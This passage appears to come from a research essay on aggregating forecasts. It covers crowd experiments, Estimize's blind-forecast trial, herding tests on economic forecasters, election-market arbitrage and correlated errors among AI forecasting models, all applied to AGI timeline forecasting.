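To combine these bets, the researchers multiplied the students' probabilities for each letter and rescaled the results to add up to one, with an adjustment for each student's attitude to risk. Multiplying is correct if everyone's evidence is separate. Seeing one H ball should triple the odds of H against any other letter, since the true letter has three balls and the others have one. But if ten students see the same H ball, multiplying their probabilities triples the odds ten times, raising them by a factor of about 59,000.

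The table shows how far the combined forecast was from the probabilities that someone who had seen every draw would give. A perfect forecast scores 0%, and a forecast that gives all ten letters an equal chance scores 100%.

| Public draws | Uncorrected | Corrected using students' reports | Corrected using the true public draws | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by all | 157% | 62% | 21% | 64% |
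| Two, seen by all (repeat) | 205% | 56% | 18% | 69% |
| One, seen by all | 152% | 43% | 22% | 81% |
| One, seen by half | 60% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Two different draws, one seen by each student | 58% | 66% | 31% | 52% |

In five earlier sessions without public draws, the uncorrected method scored between 14% and 28%. With public draws that everyone saw, it did worse than ignoring the students.

To correct for information that all the students shared, the researchers had them place a second set of bets and paid them more the more closely these matched another student's. Students couldn't see each other's private draws, so the best way to match was to bet based on what everyone knew. The researchers then divided each student's first set of probabilities by the second and multiplied the results across students. The corrected forecast was more accurate than the best individual student in all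 five sessions.

However, the correction made the forecast worse in the last session, where students had seen different public draws. That session is the most like AI forecasting, in which some people follow benchmark results and others read surveys of economists. The correction worked much better when the researchers put in the true public draws, so the error came from the students' reports of what everyone knew, not from the arithmetic. Asking AI forecasters what "everyone" has read may produce similar errors.

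The students also traded contracts on the letters. Market prices were never very accurate, but they were no less accurate with public draws than without them. Public information also distorts averages less than multiplied probabilities, because an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it. Metaculus averages its users' forecasts, so a report that all of them have read can pull the crowd's date towards the report's date but not past it.

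### What happens when people see other people's guesses

In the urn experiment, students saw the same evidence but not each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested the effect of seeing others' answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, and paid them for accurate estimates. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the other two.

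Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The narrower range of estimates was also a worse guide to the answer, because the truth more often lay near its edge or outside it. Someone who takes a narrow range of AI timelines as a sign of certainty could be misled in the same way.

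The title of the study suggests that the crowd's average became less accurate, but it didn't. A simple identity helps to explain what happened:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose two people forecast 2030 and 2040 and the event happens in 2033. Their squared errors are 9 and 49, which average 29. Each forecast is five years from their average of 2035, so the variance is 25, and the squared error of the average is 29 − 25, or 4. If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen. The Zurich students therefore became more accurate individually, while the group's average improved little or not at all.

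The group's error even fell slightly, probably because students were shown the arithmetic mean. When asked for Switzerland's population density, most students guessed below the true figure of 184 people per square kilometre, but a few guessed so high that the mean of the first answers was 2,644. Seeing the mean led students with low guesses to raise them towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues judged the group by its geometric mean, which a few huge guesses affect much less, and which started at 132.

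### Who sees whom

Everyone in the Zurich experiment saw the whole group, whereas people on the internet usually see a few others, or one person whom everyone reads. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared these arrangements using groups of 40 people, who estimated things such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person gave one estimate alone and then two more after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

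In 13 of the groups, each person was connected to four others. The error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates, with declines in 12 of the 13 groups. Individuals' errors fell more, from 0.99 to 0.76. In eight control groups, whose members saw nobody else's estimates, the group's error barely changed.

Seeing others' estimates helped because people who were further from the truth tended to change their answers more, even when the estimates they saw were equally far from their own. The average therefore moved towards the answers of the more accurate people. The model of the nine readers leaves this out, because all of its readers give the report the same weight. If AI forecasters with good private evidence defer less to a report than those with little, a crowd that has read one will do better than the model predicts.

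In another 13 groups, one central person saw the average estimate of the other 39 members, who saw only the central person's estimate. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Choosing a good central person in advance would have been hard, because accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another. A widely read expert report has a similar position among AI forecasters, although its author has usually studied the subject, whereas the central person in the experiment was chosen at random.

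In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls this centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) disagree that the network alone determines the effect of social influence. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This fits the Zurich result, where a few very high guesses happened to pull the others in the right direction.

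Forecasts of AGI are lopsided in a similar way, because some people expect it centuries from now but no forecast can be earlier than today. Showing forecasters the mean date would pull most of them later, while showing them the median, as Metaculus does, would pull about as many earlier as later. We can't say which would make their forecasts more accurate without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### A running consensus on a thousand questions

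The results of trivia experiments with only a few questions might depend on which questions were chosen. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) used 1,000 questions on 50 topics and collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people. Most questions tested knowledge or judgement, but five topics were predictions, such as whether a technology or business event would happen by a given date in 2017.

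The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw no other answers, one saw the three most recent answers, and one saw three answers from the people who said they were most confident. The last group saw the consensus so far, which was the median on numerical questions. This condition is the most similar to a forecasting platform that displays a crowd forecast.

Only seeing the consensus did clear harm. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd's most popular answer was right 72% of the time when people saw nothing and 67% when they saw the consensus. On numerical questions, the crowd beat 66% of individuals without the consensus and 63% with it. Yet the crowd's average error on those questions was smaller with the consensus, at 19% of the true value rather than 22%. This could happen if the consensus prevented a few very bad answers but made many ordinary ones slightly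 worse. A planner who mainly fears being decades wrong about AGI might therefore still prefer forecasts from people who had seen the consensus.

Showing people the consensus did harm because it preserved early mistakes. The first three people to answer a question saw no one else's answers, so whether it started well was a matter of luck. When those answers were poor, the crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but the crowds that saw the consensus did not, even though they could see how few answers it was based on.

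### The browsing records of Estimize

Da and Huang studied people making real forecasts on Estimize, a site where users predict companies' quarterly earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. About a third of the users in the study worked in finance, and many of the rest were students or worked in technology. Each company had a page that displayed the site's consensus and every user's forecast. The site's records showed who had opened that page for more than five seconds before forecasting, so the researchers didn't have to ask users whether they had looked at other people's numbers.

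The main sample has 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users, covering 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. In a typical case, 36% of the forecasts came from people who had looked at the page first. Their forecasts were more accurate than others for the same announcement by about 0.7 cents per share. Part of that difference arose because the people who looked were usually more accurate anyway. After allowing for each person's usual accuracy, the difference was about 0.3 cents.

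Da and Huang estimate that the consensus error was 3.8 cents larger when all users had looked at others' forecasts than when none had, a large increase given that the median error was three cents. But users may look more often when a company is hard to forecast, which would exaggerate the effect. When the researchers measured the error relative to that of Wall Street's consensus, which is also less accurate for such companies, the increase fell to about 0.8 cents.

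The researchers also split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the forecaster had looked at other people's forecasts, then averaged each group. The average of those who hadn't looked was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time, although their individual forecasts were usually less accurate. Their forecasts were more spread out, so more of their errors cancelled. The comparison also unfairly favored them because their group was larger. Of about 20 forecasts per announcement, roughly 13 came from people who hadn't looked and 7 from people who had, and averaging more forecasts cancels more error.

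Da and Huang say the users herded, but they count giving any weight to other people's forecasts as herding. The users did not herd in the narrower sense of staying closer to others than their own evidence warranted. When users who hadn't seen other people's forecasts made one 10 cents above the consensus, about 4 of those 10 cents were error on average. For users who had seen them, the error was about 1.5 cents, so even their forecasts were slightly too far from the consensus. As with the nine readers, the crowd lost information even though its members weren't deferring too much.

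### Blind forecasts at random

People choose whether to look at a page, and those with little information of their own may look more often. To deal with this, the researchers ran an experiment, with Estimize's permission, in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly selected companies, randomly selected users saw a page that hid the other users' forecasts and the site's consensus. The researchers paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by a different user who could see everything. The two groups of users had similar experience and past accuracy, and this time both averages contained the same number of forecasts.

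The results agreed with the browsing records. Individual blind forecasts were less accurate, by about 0.2 cents, and more spread out, but their average was more accurate in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.0001 of this happening by chance. That looks too small, because a fair coin tossed 103 times gives 62 or more heads about 2% of the time. The result is still reasonable evidence, though far from conclusive, that hiding the forecasts made the average more accurate.

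In the first round of the experiment, which covered 13 companies, the researchers could also compare the same users' forecasts before and after revision. As soon as users submitted a blind forecast, the site showed them everything it had hidden and let them revise it. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for ten companies, the average after revisions was more accurate for two, and the two averages tied for one. Estimize changed its site because of these results.

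The blind average was more accurate than the revised average for 10 of the 13 companies, but most of the margins were tiny. For Apple, the blind average had an error of 7.44 cents and the revised average 7.45. The blind average's errors were smaller by a total of 3.2 cents for those ten companies and larger by the same total for two others, with Gilead accounting for nearly all of the second total. Hiding the forecasts therefore didn't reduce the total error. The comparison supports the claim that blind averages are usually more accurate, but it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter.

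Since November 2015, Estimize has hidden other people's forecasts from all users until they have made their own. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the change. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the gain was smaller, from 62% to 67%, and could more easily have been chance. The evidence is therefore strongest for companies with 30 or fewer forecasts, and Metaculus' crowd is much larger than that. Estimize also made the change for everyone at once, so other changes on the site or in the stock market could have contributed to the gains.

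Even the blind page displayed Wall Street's consensus, which is Estimize's nearest equivalent to a set of expert reports. The experiment tested whether users should see each other's forecasts, so it can't show what would happen if Metaculus users stopped reading expert reports.

### Influence without accuracy

On Estimize, some users attracted far more attention than others. Da and Huang measured each user's influence with PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. A user scores highly if many people view their forecasts, especially people whose own forecasts get many views. Influential users had made more forecasts, but their average accuracy had no effect on their score. (The paper is inconsistent here, because one sentence says that influential users were more accurate on average.)

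Other users gave more weight to the consensus when many influential users had already forecast, so the influential users' errors could spread. If influential users forecast above the consensus on days when the company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to become less accurate. The falling price was public and suggested that they were too optimistic, but later forecasts didn't cancel the error.

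AI forecasters have even less evidence than Estimize users about whom to follow. Estimize users can check someone's record every quarter, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive. AI forecasters may therefore follow people who publish often or explain themselves well, though neither guarantees accuracy.

### Four months of argument about AI

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not move towards each other when they could see each other's answers, unlike people in the experiments described so far. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats, to estimate the chance that each threat would cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

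The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the questions in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart.
3. The Institute merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its reasoning, and participants could revise their forecasts again.

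Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would be resolved soon, for explanations that others found useful, and for predicting what other participants would say about the distant future. They therefore had good reasons to read one another closely, and they exchanged millions of words.

At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The Institute found that the two groups' forecasts had converged little, and the groups differed more on AI than on any other subject.

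In Zurich, by contrast, students' estimates moved closer together within minutes after they saw only each other's numbers. The students had little idea how many people live in a square kilometre of Switzerland, so other people's guesses were useful to them. The tournament's participants arrived with developed views about AI and could read the other side's reasons. Seeing reasons can make people less willing to defer than seeing only a number, because a reader who finds a weak step in an argument may discount its conclusion.

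The tournament is strong evidence that reading other forecasters is not enough to produce agreement. To show that two AI timelines match because one author read the other, we would need some sign that the reading changed that author's forecast, such as a forecast made beforehand.

The tournament's results don't show that AI forecasters rarely copy each other. The best-known results concern extinction, and someone who won't change their mind about that may still adopt another forecaster's date for AGI. People who join a persuasion tournament may also be harder to persuade than the average Metaculus user. And the gap between the groups isn't evidence that the members of each group reached their forecasts independently. The AI experts could have agreed with each other because they had read the same books and papers years before the tournament began.

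### What forecasting platforms hide

Estimize hides the crowd's forecast from each user until they make their own, whereas Metaculus hides it only while a question is new.

Hiding the consensus at first is useful, since a crowd that starts badly may not recover if everyone can see it. But in the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, the first three people answered blind and later participants still preserved those early mistakes. When a platform should reveal the consensus probably depends on how many people have already forecast, and the experiment didn't vary the number who answered blind. The Estimize results don't test a temporary rule like Metaculus' either.

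Comparing Metaculus users who hide the Community Prediction with other users would have the same problem as the browsing records, because those who choose to hide it may be better informed or more confident than the rest.

A blind rule makes individual forecasts less accurate, because forecasters can't use the consensus. Estimize reduces this loss of accuracy by letting them revise after they see the consensus, and the revisions measure how much they defer to it. In a sample of 104 forecasts from the first round of Estimize's experiment, users who had just seen the consensus moved about halfway towards it.

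Metaculus could make the same measurement on AGI without waiting for AGI to arrive. It could hide the crowd's date from a random half of new forecasters until they had entered their own, and record both their first and revised dates. Someone who enters 2038, sees a crowd date of 2030 and changes to 2032 has moved three-quarters of the way to the crowd's date. The average movement would estimate how much weight forecasters give to the crowd, but it would not include the influence of reports or news stories they had already read that quote the Metaculus date.

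## Whether economic forecasters and election markets follow published estimates

An experiment on Metaculus could measure how people use the crowd's date in future, but not how they used the reports they have already read. For that, researchers need records of past forecasts, and economics has the best ones. Banks and research institutes forecast growth and inflation every month. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publish theirs on known dates, and official statistics later show which forecasts were right. Elections also provide dated market prices, dated polls and a known result.

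### How professional forecasts spread through the news

In the early 2000s, the economist Christopher Carroll argued that most households don't work out their own inflation forecasts but pick up those of a few professionals through the news, much as people catch a disease. In his simplest model, everyone gets the forecast from a "common source", the news media, rather than from neighbours.

Let P be the professionals' average forecast in a given quarter, H the households' average forecast, and λ the share of households that take in the news that quarter. The other households keep their old forecast, so

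H(now) = λ × P(now) + (1 − λ) × H(last quarter)

Carroll estimated from American surveys that λ, the share of the gap between household and professional forecasts that closes each quarter, was about 0.27. Suppose professionals keep expecting 3% inflation and households start out expecting 5%. After a quarter, households expect 0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 5, or about 4.5%. After a year they expect about 3.6%, and 72% of the gap has closed.

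In this model, households' forecast is a weighted average of professional forecasts, some recent and some years old. A household survey that matches the professional forecasts therefore adds no evidence about inflation, however many people answer it.

Households that had never heard of a professional forecast would show a similar lag if they noticed rising prices a few months late, so the lag alone doesn't prove that households follow the professionals. Carroll also found that professional forecasts helped to predict later household forecasts, but not the reverse. This shows that professionals moved first, which could be because households copied them or because professionals read the same statistics sooner. Later models, which Carroll and Wang survey, focus on social contact, so people can also pick up beliefs from one another.

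### A test for herding

Professional forecasters may also follow each other, and Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test for this using stock analysts' forecasts. It has three steps:

1. Take all the forecasts that were above the consensus and find the share that turned out too high.
2. Take all the forecasts that were below the consensus and find the share that turned out too low.
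3. Average the two shares. The result is called S.

S is 0.5 if forecasters publish their best estimates, lower if they herd and higher if they anti-herd. Suppose the consensus for next year's growth is 2%, but one forecaster's best estimate from the evidence is 3%, with growth equally likely to be 2.2%, 2.6%, 3.4% or 3.8%. If the forecaster publishes 3%, the forecast will be too high in two of the four cases. A forecaster who herds and publishes 2.5% will be too high in only one, and one who anti-herds and publishes 3.5% will be too high in three.

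Averaging the two shares protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. An unexpected recession makes most forecasts too high, including those below the consensus. The first share might rise to 0.7 and the second fall to 0.3, but their average would still be 0.5.

A forecast of 2.5% could come from a forecaster whose evidence pointed to 2.5% or to 3%. Only a pattern of errors over many forecasts can distinguish the two cases, so the test needs outcomes. The test doesn't count closeness to the consensus alone as herding, so forecasters who cluster because they have all read the same statistics can still score 0.5.

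Forecasters who defer to a report can also score 0.5. Each of the nine readers gave the expert report a weight of 0.8 because that made their forecast most accurate, so their forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low. The test detects people who give others more or less weight than the evidence warrants. It can't show that forecasts are independent, although some studies that use it describe an unbiased forecaster as one who hasn't been influenced by other forecasts.

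### Private forecasters and the IMF

Frenkel, Rülke and Zimmermann (2013) used the test in *Do private sector forecasters chase after IMF or OECD forecasts?* to see whether private forecasters herd towards those organisations' forecasts. They conclude that private forecasters in the G7, seven large rich economies, intentionally place their forecasts away from the official ones, and that this lasts about three months.

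An earlier version of the study is in Zimmermann's doctoral thesis, *Trade Determinants and Current Account Forecasts*. It uses more than 60,000 forecasts of growth, inflation, government budgets and current accounts, which measure a country's trade and income flows with the rest of the world. The forecasts come from the firm Consensus Economics, which surveys banks, companies, research institutes and universities every month. Zimmermann compared the official forecasts with private ones published about two weeks later, when both groups had nearly the same information.

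For forecasts of the current year, S was 0.60 measured against the IMF and 0.57 against the OECD. It was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of 28 combinations of country and variable for the IMF, and in 18 for the OECD. Exceptions included forecasts of French inflation, where S was 0.36 against the OECD, a sign of herding.

The IMF figure fell from 0.60 in the first month to 0.57 in the second and 0.56 in the third. It was still above 0.5 when Zimmermann stopped measuring, so the effect may have lasted longer than three months.

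### How noise can look like anti-herding

A high S may arise for reasons unrelated to the IMF. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, shows that the test indicates anti-herding whenever forecasts differ because of "noise", meaning any difference that doesn't make them more accurate. Such differences can arise, for example, because forecasters use different models or hold different fixed beliefs about long-run growth.

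The earlier example shows why. Suppose the evidence still points to 3% growth, with the same four possible outcomes, but the IMF now forecasts 3% too. Two forecasters who haven't seen the IMF's figure use slightly different models and publish 2.5% and 3.5%. The higher forecast is too high in three of the four cases and the lower one is too low in three, so S is 0.75. The test indicates strong anti-herding even though neither forecaster reacted to anyone.

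Clements also analyses a version of the test that measures how large the errors are. It asks how much of the distance between a forecast and the consensus turns out, on average, to be error. If V is the variance that noise adds to that distance and I is the variance from useful information, the answer is

V / (V + I)

Among the Estimize users who hadn't looked at other people's forecasts, this fraction was about 0.4. This version of the test would classify them as anti-herding, even though they couldn't have been deliberately moving away from forecasts they hadn't seen.

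Noise could also explain why S falls in the months after an IMF forecast. As the IMF's figure ages, more of the distance between it and a new private forecast comes from recent news. This raises I while V stays the same, so the fraction that is error shrinks. Frenkel and colleagues interpret the decline as strategic behaviour weakening, but S would fall even if private forecasters ignored the IMF.

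Clements ran three tests on American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013, with conflicting results. One suggested that about 60% of inflation forecasters herded, while his version of the Bernhardt test suggested that about half of them anti-herded. A third test, which noise doesn't bias, showed little of either. Noise would produce this pattern. The pattern would also appear if forecasters could never observe the economy exactly and ignored the consensus, even though using it would help them.

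### The German Council of Economic Experts

The best evidence that forecasters react to a particular official forecast comes from Germany, where a council of economists advises the government each November. Rülke (2011), in *Do private sector forecasters desire to deviate from the German council of economic experts?*, compared the council's forecasts from 1989 to 2009 with private forecasts published a few weeks later. He found that the forecasters deliberately moved away from the council's numbers (anti-herding) on growth, unemployment and the budget deficit, but not on inflation.

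The table shows his results for current-year forecasts. The average errors are in percentage points, except for the deficit, which is in billions of euros.

| Variable | S | Council's average error | Private forecasters' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Growth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Budget deficit | 0.64 | 11.9 | 18.7 |
| Consumption | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
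| Inflation | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Investment | 0.46 | 2.44 | 1.96 |

S is clearly above 0.5 only for the three variables on which the Council was significantly more accurate than private forecasters. Rülke argues that private forecasters were less accurate because they moved away from the Council's figures to attract attention. But their lower accuracy could instead be the cause of the high S. If the Council's forecast is close to the best possible one, most of the distance between it and a private forecast is noise, and S will be high whether or not anyone has read the Council's report.

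Rülke tried to rule out a statistical accident by repeating the test with other German institutes' forecasts instead of the Council's. The results were very different, but that would also happen if those institutes' forecasts were less accurate than the Council's.

The results are also less certain than they look. The quoted standard error for growth is 0.02, based on 575 forecasts, but those forecasts cover only 21 years. If all the forecasters in a given year were on the same side of the Council's forecast, that year's outcome would make nearly all of them right or wrong together. Each year would then count as roughly one observation and the standard error would be about 0.11, so a score of 0.67 could be due to chance. Forecasters were probably more divided than that, but 0.02 may still be far too small.

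### Where private forecasters do respond

Takagi and Kucur (2008), in *Comparing the Information Contents of IMF and OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts*, measured movement instead of bias. They looked at the average private forecast just before and just after the IMF published its own, in 33 countries from 1994 to 2003, and estimated the equation

change in the private average = a + b × (IMF forecast − private average before) + c × (previous change in the private average)

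If b is 0.1 and the IMF's forecast is one percentage point above the average private forecast, that average rises by 0.1 percentage points in the next survey. The last term accounts for private forecasts that were already moving.

In the G7, b was close to zero. It was about 0.1 for both growth and inflation in the rest of western Europe, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for inflation in the Asia-Pacific region. In Latin America, private forecasters responded only to the IMF's forecasts for the following year, with a b of about 0.3 for growth and 0.6 for inflation. The OECD's forecasts had an effect similar to the IMF's in the smaller European countries and no reliable effect in the G7.

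The Latin American inflation result may depend heavily on Brazil, where forecasts were sometimes wrong by hundreds of percentage points because of very high inflation in the early 1990s. When Takagi and Kucur checked this result by resampling their data, its standard error rose from 0.01 to about 0.25.

This method doesn't need outcomes, but it doesn't reliably distinguish deference from shared information. If the IMF's staff noticed a change in the economy in April and private forecasters noticed it in May, b would be positive even if no private forecaster had read the IMF's report. The previous change in the private average strongly predicted the next change. Takagi and Kucur interpret this as herding among private forecasters, but the same pattern would appear if some banks revised their forecasts in April and others responded to the same news in May.

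Takagi and Kucur's results for the G7 are compatible with those of Frenkel and colleagues. If forecasters above the IMF's figure raised their forecasts and those below it lowered theirs, S would rise but the average wouldn't change.

### Whether reputation explains the difference

Forecasters sometimes have good reasons not to publish their best estimate. Suppose the most accurate of ten forecasters wins a prize, and nine of them forecast 2% growth, which has a 40% chance of being right. If the tenth also forecasts 2%, all ten would split the prize, so each could expect 4% of it on average. If the tenth instead forecasts 2.5%, which has only a 15% chance of being right, that forecaster could expect almost four times as much, because a win wouldn't be shared. Media attention can have the same effect, since a correct forecast is more newsworthy if nobody else made it.

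Rülke and Zimmermann both suggest that such incentives explain anti-herding. If so, banks should anti-herd more than research institutes, because they have more to gain from publicity. Rülke reports that they do, but in growth forecasts S was 0.77 for banks and 0.72 for research institutes, a gap smaller than the institutes' standard error of 0.07. His tables are also hard to reconcile, because S for all forecasters was 0.67, lower than for any of the three groups that make up the sample.

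The American survey that Clements used is a better test because it publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names, so participants can't gain publicity by standing out in it. S was still above 0.5 for more than 80% of the inflation forecasters. This suggests that noise explains much of the apparent anti-herding, although some participants may have submitted the same forecasts they publish elsewhere under their names.

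Studies of stock analysts don't settle the question. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, used the Bernhardt test and found that German analysts anti-herd in their earnings forecasts. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had been accurate before and worked for a large brokerage. Analysts with secure reputations may be more willing to stand out, but they may also have better private information, which should move their forecasts away from the consensus anyway.

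Stock analysts, by contrast, do seem to herd when they recommend buying or selling shares. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, tested for herding by measuring how share prices reacted to recommendations, so they didn't need to know which recommendations were right. Prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus, which suggests that investors expected analysts to herd and discounted the recommendations that conformed. In this study, analysts at large brokerages were more likely to herd.

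Differences in information could explain, without any appeal to reputation, why private forecasters responded to the IMF in some regions and not in others. Many banks study the American economy closely and have little to learn from an official forecast, whereas an IMF team that has recently visited a smaller country may know things the banks don't. Takagi and Kucur favour this kind of explanation. They also point out that accuracy wasn't enough to attract followers, since the OECD's growth forecasts for the G7 were more accurate than the IMF's but had no clear effect on private forecasters.

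### Election markets, polls and models

Traders in election markets can see every published poll, so their prices should be at least as accurate as a forecast based on polls alone. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared 964 polls with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, over five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

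In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) argued that comparing the market with unadjusted polls is unfair. A poll measures how people would vote today, and large leads usually shrink before election day. After they adjusted the polls for this, forecasts based on polls alone were more accurate than the market. The traders were therefore not simply copying the best available reading of the polls, or they would have been more accurate. They also did not have enough private information to make up for misreading the polls.

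If the price in an election market moves when a well-known statistical model publishes an update, traders are probably deferring to the modeller's judgement, because the model mostly reprocesses polls they have already seen. A price move after a new poll is not much evidence of deference, since the poll contains new facts about voters and a trader who reasons alone should respond to it. Expert reports on AI that contain no new measurements are similar to model updates.

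On the eve of the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's traders disagreed with the best-known statistical models. The models gave Donald Trump and Kamala Harris almost equal chances, while the traders put Trump's chance at about 60%. A French trader known as Théo had bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had commissioned polls asking people how their neighbours would vote, so at least one large trader had private information.

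Trump's victory is only weak evidence that the market knew more than the models. A 60% forecast gives an event 1.2 times the probability that a 50% forecast does, so it would take many such elections to show which source was better. The gap between the market and the models also doesn't show that most of Polymarket's traders reasoned independently, because a few very large bets may have moved the price.

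### When several prices count as one

Two markets can agree because traders profit from price differences between them. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 40 cents on one exchange and 45 cents on another. A trader can buy it for 40 cents on the first exchange and pay 55 cents on the second to bet against the candidate. The two bets cost 95 cents together, and one of them will pay $1 whoever wins. As traders do this, they push the lower price up and the higher price down until the gap is too small to cover their fees.

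Prices on two linked exchanges agree even if the traders who link them know nothing about the election. Treating the prices as two forecasts counts one forecast twice, and a third linked exchange wouldn't add an independent forecast.

Prices on different election markets can be only weakly linked. In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, Clinton and Huang (2025) found that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges in the last weeks of the campaign, and that their daily changes were only weakly related. Opportunities for a riskless profit were most common in the final two weeks.

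For AGI contracts the links should be weaker still, because traders have to wait longer for their money. If a safe investment pays 4% a year and the exchanges pay no interest, a price gap of about a third of a cent justifies the trade when the contracts settle in a month. When they settle in four years, the gap has to be about 14.5 cents, unless the trader expects the prices to converge sooner and can sell early. Two exchanges could therefore show 40% and 50% for the same AGI contract for years.

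The trade also works only if both contracts settle the same way. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 and Polymarket's on AGI by 2027 are about different events, so a trader who bets on one and against the other could lose both bets. Traders who can't make this trade can still copy prices. For example, someone on Manifold who sees a more reliable price elsewhere can move Manifold's price towards it and expect to earn play money.

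### Which tests would work on AI timelines

Takagi and Kucur's method is the easiest to apply to AI timelines because it doesn't require knowing when AGI will arrive. It needs the crowd's date just before and just after a report that gives its own date for the same event. Event studies of AI timelines use a simpler version of this comparison. The main obstacle is that forecasters define AGI differently, so the crowd may have no reason to move its date toward a report's.

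Researchers could use the LEAP survey to estimate Carroll's λ for AI, because it asks experts and the public the same questions at different times. At the speed he found for inflation, the public would close about 61% of any gap with the experts in nine months. On the question about AI's impact by 2040, the public's ratings barely changed over roughly that period. Unless the gap was already small, expert views on AI seem to reach the public much more slowly than inflation forecasts do.

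The Bernhardt test can't be run on AGI dates, but it would work on questions that resolve sooner, such as benchmark scores or METR's time horizon at the end of a given year. About 100 forecasts would be enough to distinguish a score of 0.6 from 0.5 if they were independent and evenly split above and below the consensus. Forecasts on the same question share an outcome, so a safe test would need about 100 different questions rather than 100 answers to one question. It would also need comparison forecasts from people who hadn't seen anyone else's, because noise alone could push their scores above 0.5.

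## AI systems as forecasters and as a shared source

A forecaster can now get a second opinion from an AI system in a few minutes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, the author asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch answered 7%, citing 212 sources. It took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

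The author found the match encouraging. But companies usually build these systems around one of a few large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and add instructions and search tools. Two systems may therefore use the same model, or models trained on the same text. Someone who consults both systems, or two people who have each asked one, may be counting a single source twice.

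AI systems now forecast accurately enough to be worth copying. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's own test. That comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models wouldn't overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027. By November, Astral Codex Ten reported that specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions.

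### Three models with similar errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different companies' models make different mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes/no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a 70% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has an error of +0.7.

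The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. At that correlation, the three models' forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

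Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, so the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. To check, Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, but GPT-4o and Gemini had almost no skill on those questions. Their Brier scores, which measure average squared error, were 0.242 and 0.248, compared with 0.100 for the Metaculus crowd. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

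### Why yes/no questions inflate the correlation

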